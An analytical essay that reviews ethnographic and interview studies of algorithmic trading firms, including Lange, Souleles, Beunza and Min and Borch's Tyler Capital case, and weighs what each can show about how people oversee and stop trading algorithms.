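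Dividing up the work also helps with oversight. A risk team that did not design the strategy is less likely to share the trader's hopes for it, and its loss limit works whether or not anyone understands the code. One of Lange's informants said the vertical model made it easier to comply with regulations, because the heads of trading knew who had worked on which part and could assign responsibility if something went wrong. That helps after a failure but does little for the person who has to decide what to do during one. Lange also speculates that firms may find ignorance useful because nobody can be held accountable for what they did not know. If her informant was right, the same arrangement could help a firm find who wrote the faulty code while making it harder to blame whoever was running it.

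On oversight, Lange's study mainly supports the existence claims that some firms restrict who can read the code and that some have a separate team that sets loss limits. The second claim seems to rest largely on the lawyer's description. The study also supports a practice claim about secrecy, because Lange saw the walls and filters and watched a man switch off his screen. She has no comparable observation of anyone responding to an alert. She writes that "most" traders did not know the code but gives no count, so this is not a usable frequency claim. She also does not compare failures at vertical and horizontal firms, so the study cannot support an effect claim.

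### Ignorance as something to study

Lange writes that she wants to understand how traders account for their own setting, not to generalise across the five firms. She takes her approach from Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay, who studied scientists' accounts of how their discoveries came about without assuming that the accounts were reliable. On this approach, "That I don't know" is interesting because traders say it, whether or not it is true. Lange thinks they were partly acting out the idea that a high-frequency trader should work inside a black box and not ask what is in it.

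Anyone who cites the article as proof that traders don't understand their algorithms is therefore claiming more than Lange set out to show. Lange sometimes goes further herself. She later refers to "a typical HF trading room" and writes that "the traders themselves do not understand the structure they are in", which is a claim about what they know as well as how they talk.

Lange and colleagues give a more general defense of studying ignorance in their introduction to the special issue. They argue that everyone in a market sees only part of it, so every group that shares knowledge also shares a "culture of non-knowledge". As well as trying to open the black box, they say, researchers should ask how people come to know some things and not others, and what effects this has. Lange and colleagues later called algorithms "objects of ignorance" for traders as well as researchers. O'Doherty and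 Neyland attribute both groups' ignorance to programs that make decisions people don't know about.

An inspector with a checklist might find a loss limit and a kill switch and be satisfied, without noticing that the firm had deliberately kept everyone near the switch from understanding the whole program.

The researcher and the trader are often ignorant for different reasons. Lange knew little about the algorithms because firms restricted what she saw and because she could not read code, so a programmer with better access would have learned more. A trader who is allowed to see only part of the code is limited by his employer's rules. The employer could show him the rest in an emergency, though he might not have time to understand it. Nobody at the firm can know exactly how other firms' algorithms will react to its own. One trader told Lange that he could see the trades in the market but not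 the intentions behind them, and more access inside his own firm would not have changed that. When a firm says that nobody could have foreseen what its algorithm did, it matters whether the cause was something the firm could have changed, such as its limits on access, or the unpredictable reactions of other firms' algorithms.

### How researchers get in, and what they then see

*Strategies for Obtaining Access to Secretive or Guarded Organizations*, by Torin Monahan and Jill Fisher, offers nine pieces of advice to researchers trying to get into such organisations. Every way of getting in also affects what the researcher sees. Monahan has studied surveillance and Fisher the drug-testing industry, and they have got into hospitals, clinics and "fusion centers", which the US Department of Homeland Security uses to share intelligence. They did not study trading firms, but the organisations they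 did study had similar worries about trade secrets and bad publicity.

Monahan and Fisher suggest going to industry conferences, where staff are easy to approach and may agree to a visit. They also point out that people at conferences are performing for their peers, so a researcher will hear what a firm is happy for its competitors to hear. They also suggest telephoning people named in newspapers and trade magazines, which finds those who are already comfortable talking to outsiders. Finally, they recommend approaching several organisations at once, because any of them may refuse after months of discussion. This saves time, but the study then covers only the firms that agreed.

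Once in contact, a researcher has to seem respectable and harmless. Monahan and Fisher mention their university and their funder, and explain that they are not writing an exposé. They also avoid words that alarm people. Fisher asks drug-testing companies about their routine practices instead of their "ethics", and Monahan asks about data sharing instead of "privacy". Someone studying trading firms might ask how staff monitor their algorithms and avoid the word "failure". Such questions would probably produce a good description of an ordinary day at the firm.

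Some researchers learn more by pretending to know less than they do, a tradition that makes Monahan and Fisher uneasy. Lange said she knew less about coding and finance than anyone else in the room. This may have made her seem less threatening, but it also made it harder for her to tell a simplified answer from an evasive one.

Agreements can also reassure a firm. Monahan and Fisher have signed standard non-disclosure agreements, but only when the organisation's lawyers also signed a memorandum describing the planned research. Some researchers let the organisation read their manuscripts before publication. Monahan and Fisher have not agreed to this, and they advise anyone who does to set a deadline and let the organisation request only corrections of fact. Even with these limits, an author who knows that the firm will read a manuscript may write it more gently.

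Other researchers offer help, such as writing reports, in return for access. Monahan and Fisher warn that this can lead to self-censorship and let the organisation take over the project. The chief executive who asked Lange what she had seen wanted something similar, although he did not make it a condition of access.

When an organisation keeps putting them off, Monahan and Fisher say they will be in town for two days and would like to stop by. This has worked at every site where they have tried it as a last resort. But they find that the harder it is to get permission, the less they are likely to be shown. Such visits are good for interviews and brief observation, but hardly ever for an ethnography.

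The remaining strategies do not require the organisation's permission. Researchers can file freedom-of-information requests, but these reach only documents held by public bodies, which for trading firms means whatever their regulators have on file, such as the FCA's figures on attestations. The answers can take years and may be heavily redacted. Researchers can also search the internet for reports, minutes and company filings, though a privately owned trading firm has little reason to publish any.

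Researchers can also talk to outsiders who know the organisation, such as suppliers, contractors and inspectors. Monahan and Fisher visited more than a dozen hospitals to study systems for tracking patients and equipment, and the companies that sold the systems told them about roughly twice as many. Fisher also interviewed healthy volunteers in drug trials who knew many of the clinics in their region. By and large, the clinics that had refused to let her in were the ones the volunteers complained about most.

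Nobody has shown that the same is true of trading firms, but some of the people Lange interviewed could have helped her find out. The lawyers and technology suppliers she spoke to probably worked for firms that would never have admitted her. She asked them how firms protect their secrets. If she had asked which firms had the most trouble with their algorithms, some of them might have known, though their contracts may well have forbidden them to answer.

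## One team of options traders watched at work

Most of the traders Lange visited worked alone. Daniel Souleles, an anthropologist at Copenhagen Business School, sat with a team that talked all day, and he tried to type everything they said. The seven men traded options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. They were market makers and followed 40 to 60 companies at once. Programs found trades for them and apparently made some, but the traders still judged what an option was worth and argued about which risks to take. Souleles therefore saw people working alongside algorithms more than supervising one.

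### Four weeks beside the desks

Souleles spent two weeks with the team in February 2019 and two more in May. At nine to ten hours a day, that is at most about 200 hours, during which he took some 1,000 pages of notes. In *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday* he calls the firm "TradeCo" and its city "Hub City", and gives the traders pseudonyms. Unlike Lange, he doesn't merge several firms into one. A reader can follow the team's leader, "Jeff Miller", from one scene to the next. The traders read drafts, so they could object if Souleles had misrepresented them.

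Souleles does not explain in the article how he persuaded TradeCo to let him in or what he promised in return. He knew the problem of access from studying private equity, and had published advice on it in *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied* (2018). Readers can't tell whether the firm offered him a typical team or its best one, but they do learn that Jeff's team had outlasted numerous other groups at TradeCo.

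Souleles also belonged to a larger research project on automated trading. Its members conducted 184 interviews, 69 of them his, and built a simulated market. He writes that this work let him triangulate what he saw at the desks, though he doesn't show which of the traders' statements he checked against which interviews.

The traders sometimes talked faster than he could type. For publication he also cut some remarks, condensed others and filled out clipped sentences, so the dialogue is close to what people said but is not a transcript.

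### Puzzling trades

One day, a scene that lasted less than thirty seconds began when Brandon Price, a member of the team, complained that he couldn't stop buying VXX, a product tied to an index of stock-market volatility. "I really don't even understand how we do these trades," he said, and he swore at himself for not having sold. The game show *The Price Is Right* was on television, and everyone shouted when a contestant played for a new car. Jeff told a trader from another group that Brandon had put the programme on because he was in a bad mood. Souleles said only that he wished people watched it at his own workplace.

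If an interviewer had asked Brandon what he does about trades he doesn't understand, he would probably have described something sensible, such as checking his position or asking a colleague. In the published exchange, he grumbles and nobody asks what he means, so we don't learn what was wrong. Souleles suggests that automated trades were "perhaps getting away from their intended targets". But a market maker who has posted bids buys whenever other people want to sell, so Brandon may have been complaining about a program that was working properly on a bad day. Asking him at the desk, as Duterme did with the Belgian currency trader, might have settled it.

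A longer argument was about the car maker Tesla. Jeff thought its shares were overpriced and was exasperated that bad news never seemed to hurt them. Walt Bennett, the partner who supervised the office, suggested buying options that would pay off if the price fell. Brandon told Jeff, "We do whatever you say." Jeff answered, "I don't want this to be shifted to me," and asked for a vote, but Brandon said he didn't care and Tony Ellis, another trader, was indifferent. Jeff complained that the position had been "rotting". Then he noticed that Tesla seemed to be on one of the exchanges with "the scanner", TradeCo's program for finding trades, and said, "We can see what happens."

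An interviewer could easily have learned, correctly, that Jeff led the team and that its members discussed large positions together. But the interviewer would probably have missed Jeff trying to share his authority and his colleagues handing it back, while a program apparently remained in use. Firms and regulators like to name one person as responsible for an algorithm, but this scene shows that naming someone may reveal little about who decides whether to keep using it. The team was arguing about an investment, though, and might have acted much faster on an obvious malfunction.

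The record has the least detail about the decision itself. At one point Souleles notes only that there was a long discussion about whether to trade Tesla. He reports that the team settled on a bet timed to a debt payment Tesla owed on 1 March, and that they would sell 5,000 shares short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Nobody announces this decision in the published dialogue. Jeff says they should talk more later and leaves for the trading pit. Souleles may have seen the orders go in, but he writes only that the team "likely" made money. The firm's records would show what it traded and whether a person or the scanner sent the orders.

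When a politician or central banker spoke, futures on the S&P 500 index moved almost at once and individual shares followed, sometimes by 2 per cent within an hour or two. The team also had a poor understanding of who or what set off these cascades. They joked that whenever prices fell, an official would appear on the news, usually on a Friday, to talk them up again so that Americans could cash in their retirement accounts and buy jet skis. They had "Jetski Friday" T-shirts made and wore them on Fridays.

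An interviewer would probably have heard this complaint too, since the traders voiced it openly. The T-shirts show that the bafflement was a settled part of the team's week rather than an opinion produced for a visitor. Souleles does not use market data to test whether prices really rose on such Fridays. A kill switch would not have helped the traders much, because they could have withdrawn from the market but did not know what they were withdrawing from or when it would be safe to return.

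In *Whoosh Goes the Market* (2024), his book based on this fieldwork, Souleles describes glitch-prone computer systems and traders who distrust machine learning and talk openly about their jobs disappearing. People who expect a machine to replace them have a reason to notice and repeat its faults, and a manager who bought the machine has a reason to play them down.

### Work that happened elsewhere

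Some of the people who matter for oversight came to the desks only briefly. Walt stopped by, asked how the day was going, suggested a trade and said he would see Jeff at lunch. If he and the other partners discussed how much the team could afford to lose, Souleles did not hear it. Jeff also sometimes left the desks to go to the pit.

The traders wrote some code themselves, unlike the traders in Lange's "vertical" firms. But Souleles doesn't say who built the scanner, who could change its rules or who would have repaired it. If it went wrong, the team might see strange trades while a developer in another room found the cause. Risk staff are even harder to observe from a trader's desk, because when an automatic limit blocks an order, a fieldworker hears nothing about it unless the trader complains.

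Souleles's method made this problem worse in one respect. He recorded mostly talk, so his notes might omit a trader who noticed a fault and silently cancelled his orders with two clicks, but would include one who complained loudly and did nothing. The study also leaves out the groups that had come and gone at TradeCo, whose former members might have had more to tell about failure than a team that was still profitable.

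### The visitor and his hosts

Souleles writes that, "as near as I could tell," the team did not act or trade differently while he sat there. He has some reason to think so, because their money was at stake and they mostly ignored him. They also swore, gambled and watched game shows in front of him, which people on their best behaviour would presumably avoid. But he had not seen the team before he arrived, so he had nothing to compare. Trading records from the weeks before and after each visit could have helped.

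Souleles's presence could also have affected only some of the traders' behaviour. A trader may be relaxed about being seen watching television but careful about being seen raising a risk limit. The traders evidently kept in mind that somebody would read his notes, since they joked a few times that he might secretly be a regulator and at other times made sure he wrote down something they thought important.

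Souleles helped set off the article's central scene. After Walt proposed betting against Tesla, Souleles laughed, because the company came up so often and annoyed Jeff so much. Jeff responded that it was ironic to want to make this bet on the day he was giving up, and the argument about who should decide followed. Jeff might have started it anyway, since his boss had just suggested the trade.

A researcher's sympathy for the people he studies can be hard to detect in his account. Souleles writes that at the time "Jeff was right about basically everything" concerning Tesla, yet he notes elsewhere that Tesla made the debt payment Jeff had expected it to miss. Jeff's team was also betting against the company, and traders who are losing money on a share have a motive to call its price irrational. Souleles also accepts Jeff's view that the team did not trade aggressively and mostly posted offers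 for others to take. Souleles could see the screens and may have been right, but a market maker would also want a visitor to describe him that way.

The traders read his drafts, which may also have softened his portrait of them. In *How to think about people who don't want to be studied*, Souleles points out that anthropologists designed many of their ethical norms to protect people with little power, and that studying the powerful raises special concerns. A pseudonym can protect a villager from the police, for example, but it may also protect a trading firm from questions about its controls.

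### Going back to a Wall Street trading room

Daniel Beunza, one of the three Foresight interviewers, learned how much he had missed at a trading desk by going back to the people he had watched. He did his first fieldwork between 1999 and 2003 in the share-derivatives trading room of a bank he calls International Securities. He spent a year and made two failed attempts elsewhere before a fellow student introduced him to "Bob", the manager who let him in. He made 65 visits of one to seven hours each, which may add up to no more time than Souleles spent at TradeCo. Unlike Souleles, he then carried out 23 follow-up visits and interviews, the last in 2015.

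In the book that resulted, *Taking the Floor* (2019), Beunza revises his earlier conclusions. He had thought that the traders coordinated mainly through the room's layout, screens and other devices. He later learned that Bob had deliberately built the cooperation Beunza admired, using norms that Bob enforced in person. During the fieldwork, Beunza had not heard top managers debate strategy. Years later, people were willing to discuss decisions and mistakes that had been too sensitive at the time. In 2006, for example, he learned about Bob's part in a losing trade from 2001.

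MacKenzie (2022), in *Baboon Sociology?*, uses Beunza's later interviews to counter Jerolmack and Khan's attack on interviews, because they corrected what Beunza had concluded from observation. The point is fair, although Beunza could ask such good questions partly because he had observed the traders. This suggests that researchers studying oversight could return to interview a trading team several years after observing it, when the people who halted an algorithm, or failed to, have left the firm.

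Beunza calls Bob's method "proximate control". Bob distrusted Value at Risk, a formula banks use to estimate how much they might lose, and relied on regular conversations with each trader. He seated traders close together and banned stacked monitors so he could see their faces. Beunza argues that managers who supervise through models make it easier for their staff to stop thinking about right and wrong, and that proximity works against this.

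In *What Does Taking the Floor Do?*, José Ossandón (2022), an organisation scholar at Copenhagen Business School, argues that the book is a study of Bob rather than a firm. He reads it as the story of a master and his disciple, in which Beunza's concepts are Bob's lessons put into theoretical language. Ossandón calls the book carefully written and does not accuse it of inaccuracy. But if he is right, Beunza's main source for the idea that proximate control works was Bob, who practised it.

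Beunza (2022), in *Can Baboons Save Wall Street?*, largely agreed. He confirmed that the book is about management and adopts "the local perspective of a single manager", and he defended this by arguing that organisations and their norms had been central to the 2008 financial crisis. He did not answer the comparison with a disciple. One of the traders he interviewed again also praised how Bob had run the floor, so he did not rely only on Bob's word. His account of Bob's previous bank, where derivatives traders had abused their customers, has firmer support from an independent report, commissioned by regulators, that found serious management failures there. No such report supports his favourable account of International Securities.

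Long acquaintance with the people he studies can affect what an ethnographer sees as well as whom he believes. In *The Making of Organizational Researchers*, the sociologist Katherine Chen (2022), a friend of Beunza's since graduate school, draws attention to a scene in which a man trying to call the Department of Motor Vehicles reached the trading desk by mistake. A trader played along, frightened him with remarks about his national origin and told him to come in with a urine sample, while colleagues listened and laughed. Chen observes that Beunza calls the joke insensitive in his book, voicing his discomfort years later. She asks what happens when nobody enforces norms across an organisation. An observer who wants to stay may put off that question, and he could just as easily do so when a trader ignores an alarm.

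### Claims that one desk can support

Brandon's remark, if he meant it literally, would be evidence against a firm's claim that its traders always understand the trades their systems make. Souleles's fieldwork also supports modest claims about how this team worked, such as that its members thought aloud about odd prices and that its leader did not always want the last word.

Frequency is harder to establish, but Souleles's notes could help. He tabulates the traders' profanity in an appendix to the book. Someone could search the same notes for every mention of a fault and record what the traders said and did next. The count would cover only one team over four weeks, and it would leave out faults that people handled silently or never noticed.

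Serious failures are probably too rare for a fieldworker to count on seeing one during a short stay. If a team had one runaway algorithm a year on average, a fieldworker who stayed for 20 of the year's roughly 250 trading days would have about an 8 per cent chance of seeing it. Souleles describes no emergency shutdown in the article, as one would expect whether TradeCo's controls were excellent or poor.

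He also claims that traders who supervise algorithms have less and less control over what the algorithms do. Two visits three months apart cannot show such a trend. The traders' memories of working in the pits, before computers did so much, are relevant evidence, but people who fear for their jobs may remember having had more control than they did.

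## Tyler Capital, a machine-learning firm that let itself be named

Souleles's fieldwork was part of AlgoFinance, a larger project that Christian Borch ran from Copenhagen Business School with European Research Council funding. In a 2020 post on the blog of the journal Big Data & Society, one member wrote that the team had four social scientists and three people from the hard sciences, and that it combined fieldwork with large computer simulations of securities markets.

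Between September 2017 and December 2020 the team held 189 interviews, typically about an hour long, at 141 institutions, mostly firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. It did much less direct observation. *Algorithmic Finance*, the team's report to its funder in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, mentions observing two trading firms. One was presumably Souleles's TradeCo. The other, Tyler Capital in London, gave the researchers their closest look at how a firm handles a failure.

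The team's publications give different totals for the interviews. Hansen and Borch (2021) draw on 182 in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, Souleles on 184, Min and Borch on 189, and Borch on 213 in *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*. The team evidently kept adding to one collection, so if several of these articles agree, that may be because they rest on the same interviews.

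### What the firm opened up

Tyler Capital trades its own money, mainly in futures on the Chicago exchange, and had about 50 staff when Min and Borch studied it. They write that it has relied entirely on machine learning since 2014. Its staff feed market data to a system that works out the strategies, whereas at the firms Lange described, a trader thought of a strategy and developers turned it into code.

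From November 2017, Min and Borch held 23 formal interviews with 18 people, more than a third of the staff, from every team and every level. They visited three times in a year and a half, for a couple of days each time. The firm gave them access cards and let them observe every part of the organisation and sit in on management meetings. They also spent most of a day away from the office with the chief technology officer.

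Min and Borch had only about six days, compared with Souleles's four weeks, but their great advantage was access to documents. They read 324 pages of confidential material, including incident reports and the firm's instructions for handling incidents, and the managers granted every request for more. Incident reports record dates, the order of events and decisions, which people interviewed months later tend to get wrong.

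### The day both cables broke

Min and Borch's main example dates from February 2017. Tyler Capital's trading system ran on a server in Aurora, Illinois, next to the Chicago exchange's computers, and staff in London monitored its orders over an outside company's high-speed network. That company had placed its two cables under the Atlantic far apart so that one accident would not cut both, but a ship dragging its anchor did.

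The system kept trading because the server in Illinois could reach the exchange without London, but staff had lost their fast means of watching and managing it. An automatic alert notified them, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had written in advance. He worked with the firm's engineers, the network company and the exchange to find the cause and judge what it meant for the business. He also turned on the exchange's manual monitoring tool, but decided that it was not good enough because it was slightly slower than the lost connection. He pressed the kill switch, and the firm withdrew from the market almost 30 minutes after staff learned of the outage.

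The network came back about twelve hours later. Staff then checked the whole system, reconciled every order and kept a backup network running for another twelve hours. They also held a post-mortem to find the root cause and judge their own response.

Min and Borch saw none of this, since they held their first interview at the firm nine months later. They write in their methods section that "we tracked relevant members' activities during an incident", which could give the impression that they were present. For the cable incident, they must have reconstructed those activities from the incident report and from what people remembered. They quote one phrase from internal documents but do not otherwise say which details come from the report and which from interviews.

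The report is much better evidence than a manager's general assurance, though staff wrote it about their own conduct. Min and Borch cite no outside source for the cable break. Outside records should exist, because the network company knows when its cables failed, and the exchange should know when Tyler Capital's orders disappeared. Because Tyler Capital is named, anyone who holds those records can compare them with the published account, which nobody can do for Lange's composite.

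The account also leaves out details that matter for oversight. Min and Borch do not explain how the instruction to stop got from London to Illinois with both cables down. The firm presumably had a slower route, perhaps the exchange's tool or a backup line, because a kill switch that depended on the same link as the monitoring would have failed along with it. Min and Borch also do not report how many orders the system sent during those 30 minutes, or what happened to any contracts it already held.

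Even with these gaps, the incident supports a practice claim better than anything Lange or Souleles describes. On a known occasion, the head of trading at a named firm stopped a system that was, as far as anyone knew, working properly, and gave up whatever it would have earned in the next twelve hours. He was not simply obeying MiFID II, the EU law that now requires firms to monitor their algorithms properly, because it took effect only in 2018. But legislators had passed it in 2014, and the firm must have known it was coming.

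The incident is weaker evidence of whether staff can recognise a malfunctioning algorithm. A broken connection is easy to identify because the data stop arriving. Nobody had to decide whether a strange run of purchases was a fault or a clever trade, a decision on which a trader, a developer and a risk team might each wait for the others.

Min and Borch use the incident to illustrate the five habits that researchers attribute to high-reliability organisations. Some of the matches are convincing. The post-mortem is clearly an attempt to learn from a small failure, and stopping the system over a lost connection shows a preoccupation with what might go wrong. Others are looser. One of the five habits is deferring to expertise instead of rank, and Min and Borch see this in the head of trading leading the response instead of the machine-learning experts. But the head of trading was also a senior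 manager, and a response led by the machine-learning experts could also have counted as deference to expertise.

Min and Borch say they found several more examples of careful risk management, but they describe only a few. They had the firm's incident reports, so they could perhaps have told readers how many incidents occurred in a given year, how many ended with the kill switch, and how long each decision took. Even from one firm, such figures on human oversight would have been rare. Instead they write, without giving figures, that algorithmic trading firms routinely press the kill switch when they face excessive losses.

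### Half an hour, and who else stopped

Min and Borch point out that 30 minutes is a long time when programs react in millionths of a second. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Most of the losses in the Flash Crash of 2010 came in less than five minutes. If a similar crash had begun when the cables broke, Tyler Capital's staff would have made their decision at about the time prices recovered.

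Trading at Tyler Capital was unaffected, and Min and Borch think most firms would have reacted much faster to a critical failure. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Part of the delay came from the procedure. Before anyone pressed the switch, staff reported the incident, called key people together, assessed the risk and compared possible responses. A firm that considers the loss of monitoring reason enough to stop could stop trading first and do these things afterwards, or program the server to stop by itself when it loses contact with London. Min and Borch similarly conclude that careful staff probably need extensive automatic controls as a backup.

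Automatic stops can also cause trouble. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's own data feed ran about eight thousandths of a second late, but the data it sent to the public feed were more than 20 seconds late on average for several shares. Many trading firms compare the two feeds to check their data. When the feeds disagreed, these firms' programs stopped trading, as intended, leaving even fewer buyers in a falling market. US regulators concluded in their report that these pauses did not play a dominant role. Min and Borch side with later researchers who consider the delayed data a critical part of the crash.

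Min and Borch conclude that a precaution can be sensible for each firm but harmful when many firms take it at once. They suggest that regulators might require market makers to stay in the market for longer. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for derivatives, for instance, required them to be present for only half of a normal trading day. Min and Borch accept that such a requirement would have to let firms use the kill switch in cases like the broken cables.

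A claim about effects needs a comparison between firms. The cable incident might have allowed one on a small scale, because other trading firms may well have relied on the same network. If so, they lost their connection at the same time, and each had to decide whether to stop. Min and Borch do not mention what any other firm did, though the team was about to interview people at 140 other institutions and could have asked. The answers would have shown how unusual Tyler Capital's caution was, and perhaps whether the firms that carried on came to any harm.

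The project's simulations could in principle help, since a researcher can run the same artificial market once with firms that stop and once with firms that carry on. CORDIS reports that the simulations gave insights into the conditions under which algorithm-dominated markets become fragile. How far such a result applies to real firms depends on how realistic the simulated ones are, and the team calls its framework only "semi-realistic".

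### A disaster rehearsed with lawyers

In the autumn of 2018 Tyler Capital hired a leading US law firm that specialises in financial regulation and litigation to run what Min and Borch call a simulated enforcement exercise. The exercise began with a simulated market disruption, to test how the trading system would cope. A mock litigation followed, in which Tyler Capital had to answer the sort of questions a regulator would ask.

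In the scenario, the system's strategies interacted badly, built up large and aggressive positions and set off a market panic while the firm's usual monitoring was out of order. Staff could make this happen only by relaxing some of the controls. A senior software engineer explained that they needed the system to do things "that it's not actually allowed to do".

The law firm concluded that the protections around the system were "extremely strong". Tyler Capital had paid for that opinion, and the engineer's description suggests that the firm also helped to write the scenario. A law firm doesn't necessarily flatter its clients, because a client that might face a real regulator will want to hear about its weaknesses first. But a client can choose its lawyers and decide whether outsiders read their conclusions. Lawyers are also better placed to judge whether a firm can justify its procedures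 than whether its software works.

The need to relax the controls suggests that the ordinary limits would have blocked this particular disaster. It also means that the exercise assumed some of the limits had failed. This does happen, and one of the Foresight interviewees knew of a firm that had accidentally switched off a protection across all its markets. Min and Borch do not report how long staff took to notice the simulated failure or to stop it.

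The researchers had been in contact with the firm for about a year by then, but they do not describe attending the exercise. They quote the engineer and internal documents, so this account too is probably a reconstruction. The most persuasive sign that the firm wanted more than a certificate is that it formalised and strengthened some of its monitoring procedures even after the verdict of "extremely strong".

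### Why the firm gave its name

Min and Borch call the waiver of anonymity rare, though some of MacKenzie's informants also agreed to be named. They explain that Tyler Capital waived it because its managers and staff regarded the firm as exceptional, a pioneer of machine learning in trading and a leader in risk management, and hoped to set a standard for the industry, which an anonymous firm could not do. Setting the standard could also pay, because if regulators adopted Tyler Capital's practices as the norm, its competitors would bear the cost of catching up.

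The firm had sought attention before the researchers arrived. *Prop Shop Culture*, a profile of the firm's chief technology officer, Chris Donnan, in the trade publication WatersTechnology, dates from about 2016, judging by his remark that he had been there two years. It describes a roof terrace with a miniature putting course and the firm's aim of becoming a dominant player in trading driven by machine learning. WatersTechnology's *Tyler Capital* page lists other coverage that mentions the firm, including reports on industry panels in 2015 and 2016.

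A proprietary trading firm has no clients, but it does have to recruit. The profile presents the firm's culture as a way to attract good people, and in it Donnan says the firm has an almost extreme "no jerks" rule. An academic article that shows staff calmly following a procedure while both cables are down would also help with recruiting.

Openness may also have been less risky for Tyler Capital than for firms with the short, easily copied programs that Lange described. Donnan told the magazine that applying an off-the-shelf model to generic data does not work, and that nearly all of the firm's technology was its own. A visitor cannot memorise a trained model and the data behind it. This is an inference, but it would explain why the firm could hand out access cards and still protect its business.

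These motives gave the firm reasons to welcome a study of its safeguards and to talk about incidents it had handled well, though they didn't require anybody to lie. Min and Borch admit that naming the firm could make criticism less comfortable for them, but they report no limits on their data or analysis and no pressure, open or tacit, to present a flattering picture. In their acknowledgements they say they are "immensely grateful" to Donnan, the chief executive Mike Bushore and their colleagues. Such thanks are normal and, after three years of help, probably sincere, and that gratitude is one reason criticism is uncomfortable.

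Naming the firm also creates a risk for the employees quoted. Min and Borch quote "a senior software engineer", and in a company of 50, colleagues could probably guess who that was. An engineer who thought the head of trading had hesitated too long could have said so with less risk at an anonymous firm.

### The charge of a rose-tinted account

Min and Borch raise this objection to their own work, borrowing the term "rose-tinted" from Nathan Coombs. Coombs studied a 2013 German law that required firms to tag their orders so that regulators could trace which algorithm had sent them. He found that the law had strengthened the position of compliance officers within their firms, but he acknowledged that his account might seem rose-tinted because the regulators he interviewed could have been too optimistic about their own work. Min and Borch concede that their informants also had an interest in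 presenting their firms as reliable, especially after years of bad press about high-frequency trading.

The researchers reply that they checked what people told them against documents, their own observations, and the accounts of other informants at different levels and in different teams. These checks convinced them that the firm's commitment was genuine and not "window dressing". They also point out that they published the 30-minute figure even though it was unflattering.

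This kind of cross-checking catches some errors well. If the head of trading had falsely claimed he stopped the system within a minute, the engineers or the incident report could have contradicted him. If the managers had described a procedure that nobody used, junior staff in another team might not have recognized it when the researchers asked.

Comparing sources is much less useful for catching errors that the whole firm shares. Staff had held a joint post-mortem on the cable incident months before Min and Borch first interviewed anyone there. By then the staff had probably settled on one version of what happened, and hearing it from 18 people adds little to hearing it from one. The documents aren't independent either, since the same people wrote them. Comparing sources also cannot reveal a fault that nobody noticed or wrote down.

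Outsiders could have provided a stronger check. People at the network company, the exchange and the regulator dealt with Tyler Capital but did not depend on it for their jobs. Former employees might have been the most useful, and there were probably some to ask, since the trade-press profile gives the firm 75 staff, in London and Singapore, and Min and Borch give it about 50. They do not mention interviewing anyone who had left.

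The charge also covers two separate questions, whether the firm was sincere and whether its controls worked. Min and Borch have a good case that the firm was sincere. Stopping a system while it is trading normally costs money, as does hiring a law firm, and nothing they report suggests that staff were pretending. But a sincere firm's controls can still fail, and staff did not have to stop a real algorithm that was doing harm in either of the article's examples.

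Min and Borch write that Tyler Capital has "likely gone further than most" other firms in adopting the habits of high-reliability organisations. They had much more evidence about Tyler Capital than about the others, including 23 interviews, visits and hundreds of pages of documents. If those interviews are among the project's 189, the other 140 institutions averaged fewer than 1.2 interviews each. A firm with equally careful procedures could have looked ordinary in a single hour's conversation, particularly one that was mostly about something else. Min and Borch are probably right, because few trading firms can have staged a mock prosecution of themselves, but they learned too little about the other firms to rank them.

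They argue that the case is still informative because owners who risk their own capital have a strong incentive to supervise closely, and because all such firms face the same markets. The second reason is stronger. Any firm that monitors a distant server can lose its connection, so the case reveals a kind of risk that other firms also face. It can't show how those firms would respond. The owners' incentive doesn't settle that either, because owners want to keep earning as well as protect their capital.

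### Watching a system that writes its own strategies

Tyler Capital also differs from the other firms in that its system produces the strategy, which may explain why its head of trading was so unwilling to let the system run unwatched. A trader who designs a strategy knows roughly what the program should do, and can suspect a fault when it does something else. At Tyler, nobody has a written intention to compare with the program's orders. Staff have to judge it largely by what it does, so being unable to watch it is a bigger problem for them.

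Hansen and Borch argue that firms across the industry use machine learning to reduce their uncertainty about markets, but in doing so take on a new and deeper uncertainty about the models. CORDIS reports a rift between algorithmic traders who have embraced such models and others who distrust them because their decisions are not intuitive.

Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, study how one trading firm tries to explain the predictions of its deep neural network, a kind of model whose reasoning is especially hard to follow. The abstract does not name the firm, though Tyler Capital would fit the description. They find that these efforts involve picturing both the machine in human terms (anthropomorphism) and people in machine terms (technomorphism), and they liken the relationship between people and the machine to companionship between species.

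The comparison suggests that staff might supervise a trading system by learning its habits, as a shepherd learns to anticipate a dog without knowing anything about its brain. But a dog can still surprise an experienced handler in a situation that neither has met before, and supervisors matter most in those situations. The work people put into explaining a model is evidence of a practice, but it doesn't show that their explanations are correct. One could test the explanations by asking staff to predict what the system will do with market data it has not yet seen, then comparing their predictions with its orders.

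Borch's article on knowledge risk, meaning the harm that can come from using or lacking certain knowledge, treats the problem as one of delegation. Delegation can create what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the party given a task may have different goals from the one who assigned it, or know things that the other does not. Managers have long had this problem with their traders. According to a ScienceNordic article, they struggle to keep track of the algorithms their traders develop, and a firm's own programs can end up trading against each other, which can be illegal. Tyler Capital had an answer to the problem of tracking algorithms. Donnan told the trade press that the firm was building a single platform for all its trading, and he criticised competitors for their separate "silos". A single platform makes it easier to see everything the firm is doing, but it doesn't make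 a neural network easier to understand.

Borch has since collected this work in *Trading Beyond Understanding*, which Stanford University Press published in March 2026. The University of Copenhagen, where he now teaches, says the book draws on over a decade of fieldwork, including more than 200 interviews. The Carlsberg Foundation's grant notice, *Curating Independent Machines* (2022), lists about 1.07 million Danish kroner for a monograph on the same subject, presumably this one. So a research council and a foundation appear to have paid for most of this research, and no source mentions money from a trading firm.

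The book's long time span could be its main contribution to the question of access. Someone who has followed the industry for ten years can go back to people after they have changed jobs, as Beunza did, and see which confident predictions came true. The book also bears on oversight, since Borch asks how to understand markets in which human judgement is no longer central. It is unclear from descriptions of the book how much of the fieldwork took place inside firms, which matters more for claims about supervision than the number of interviews.

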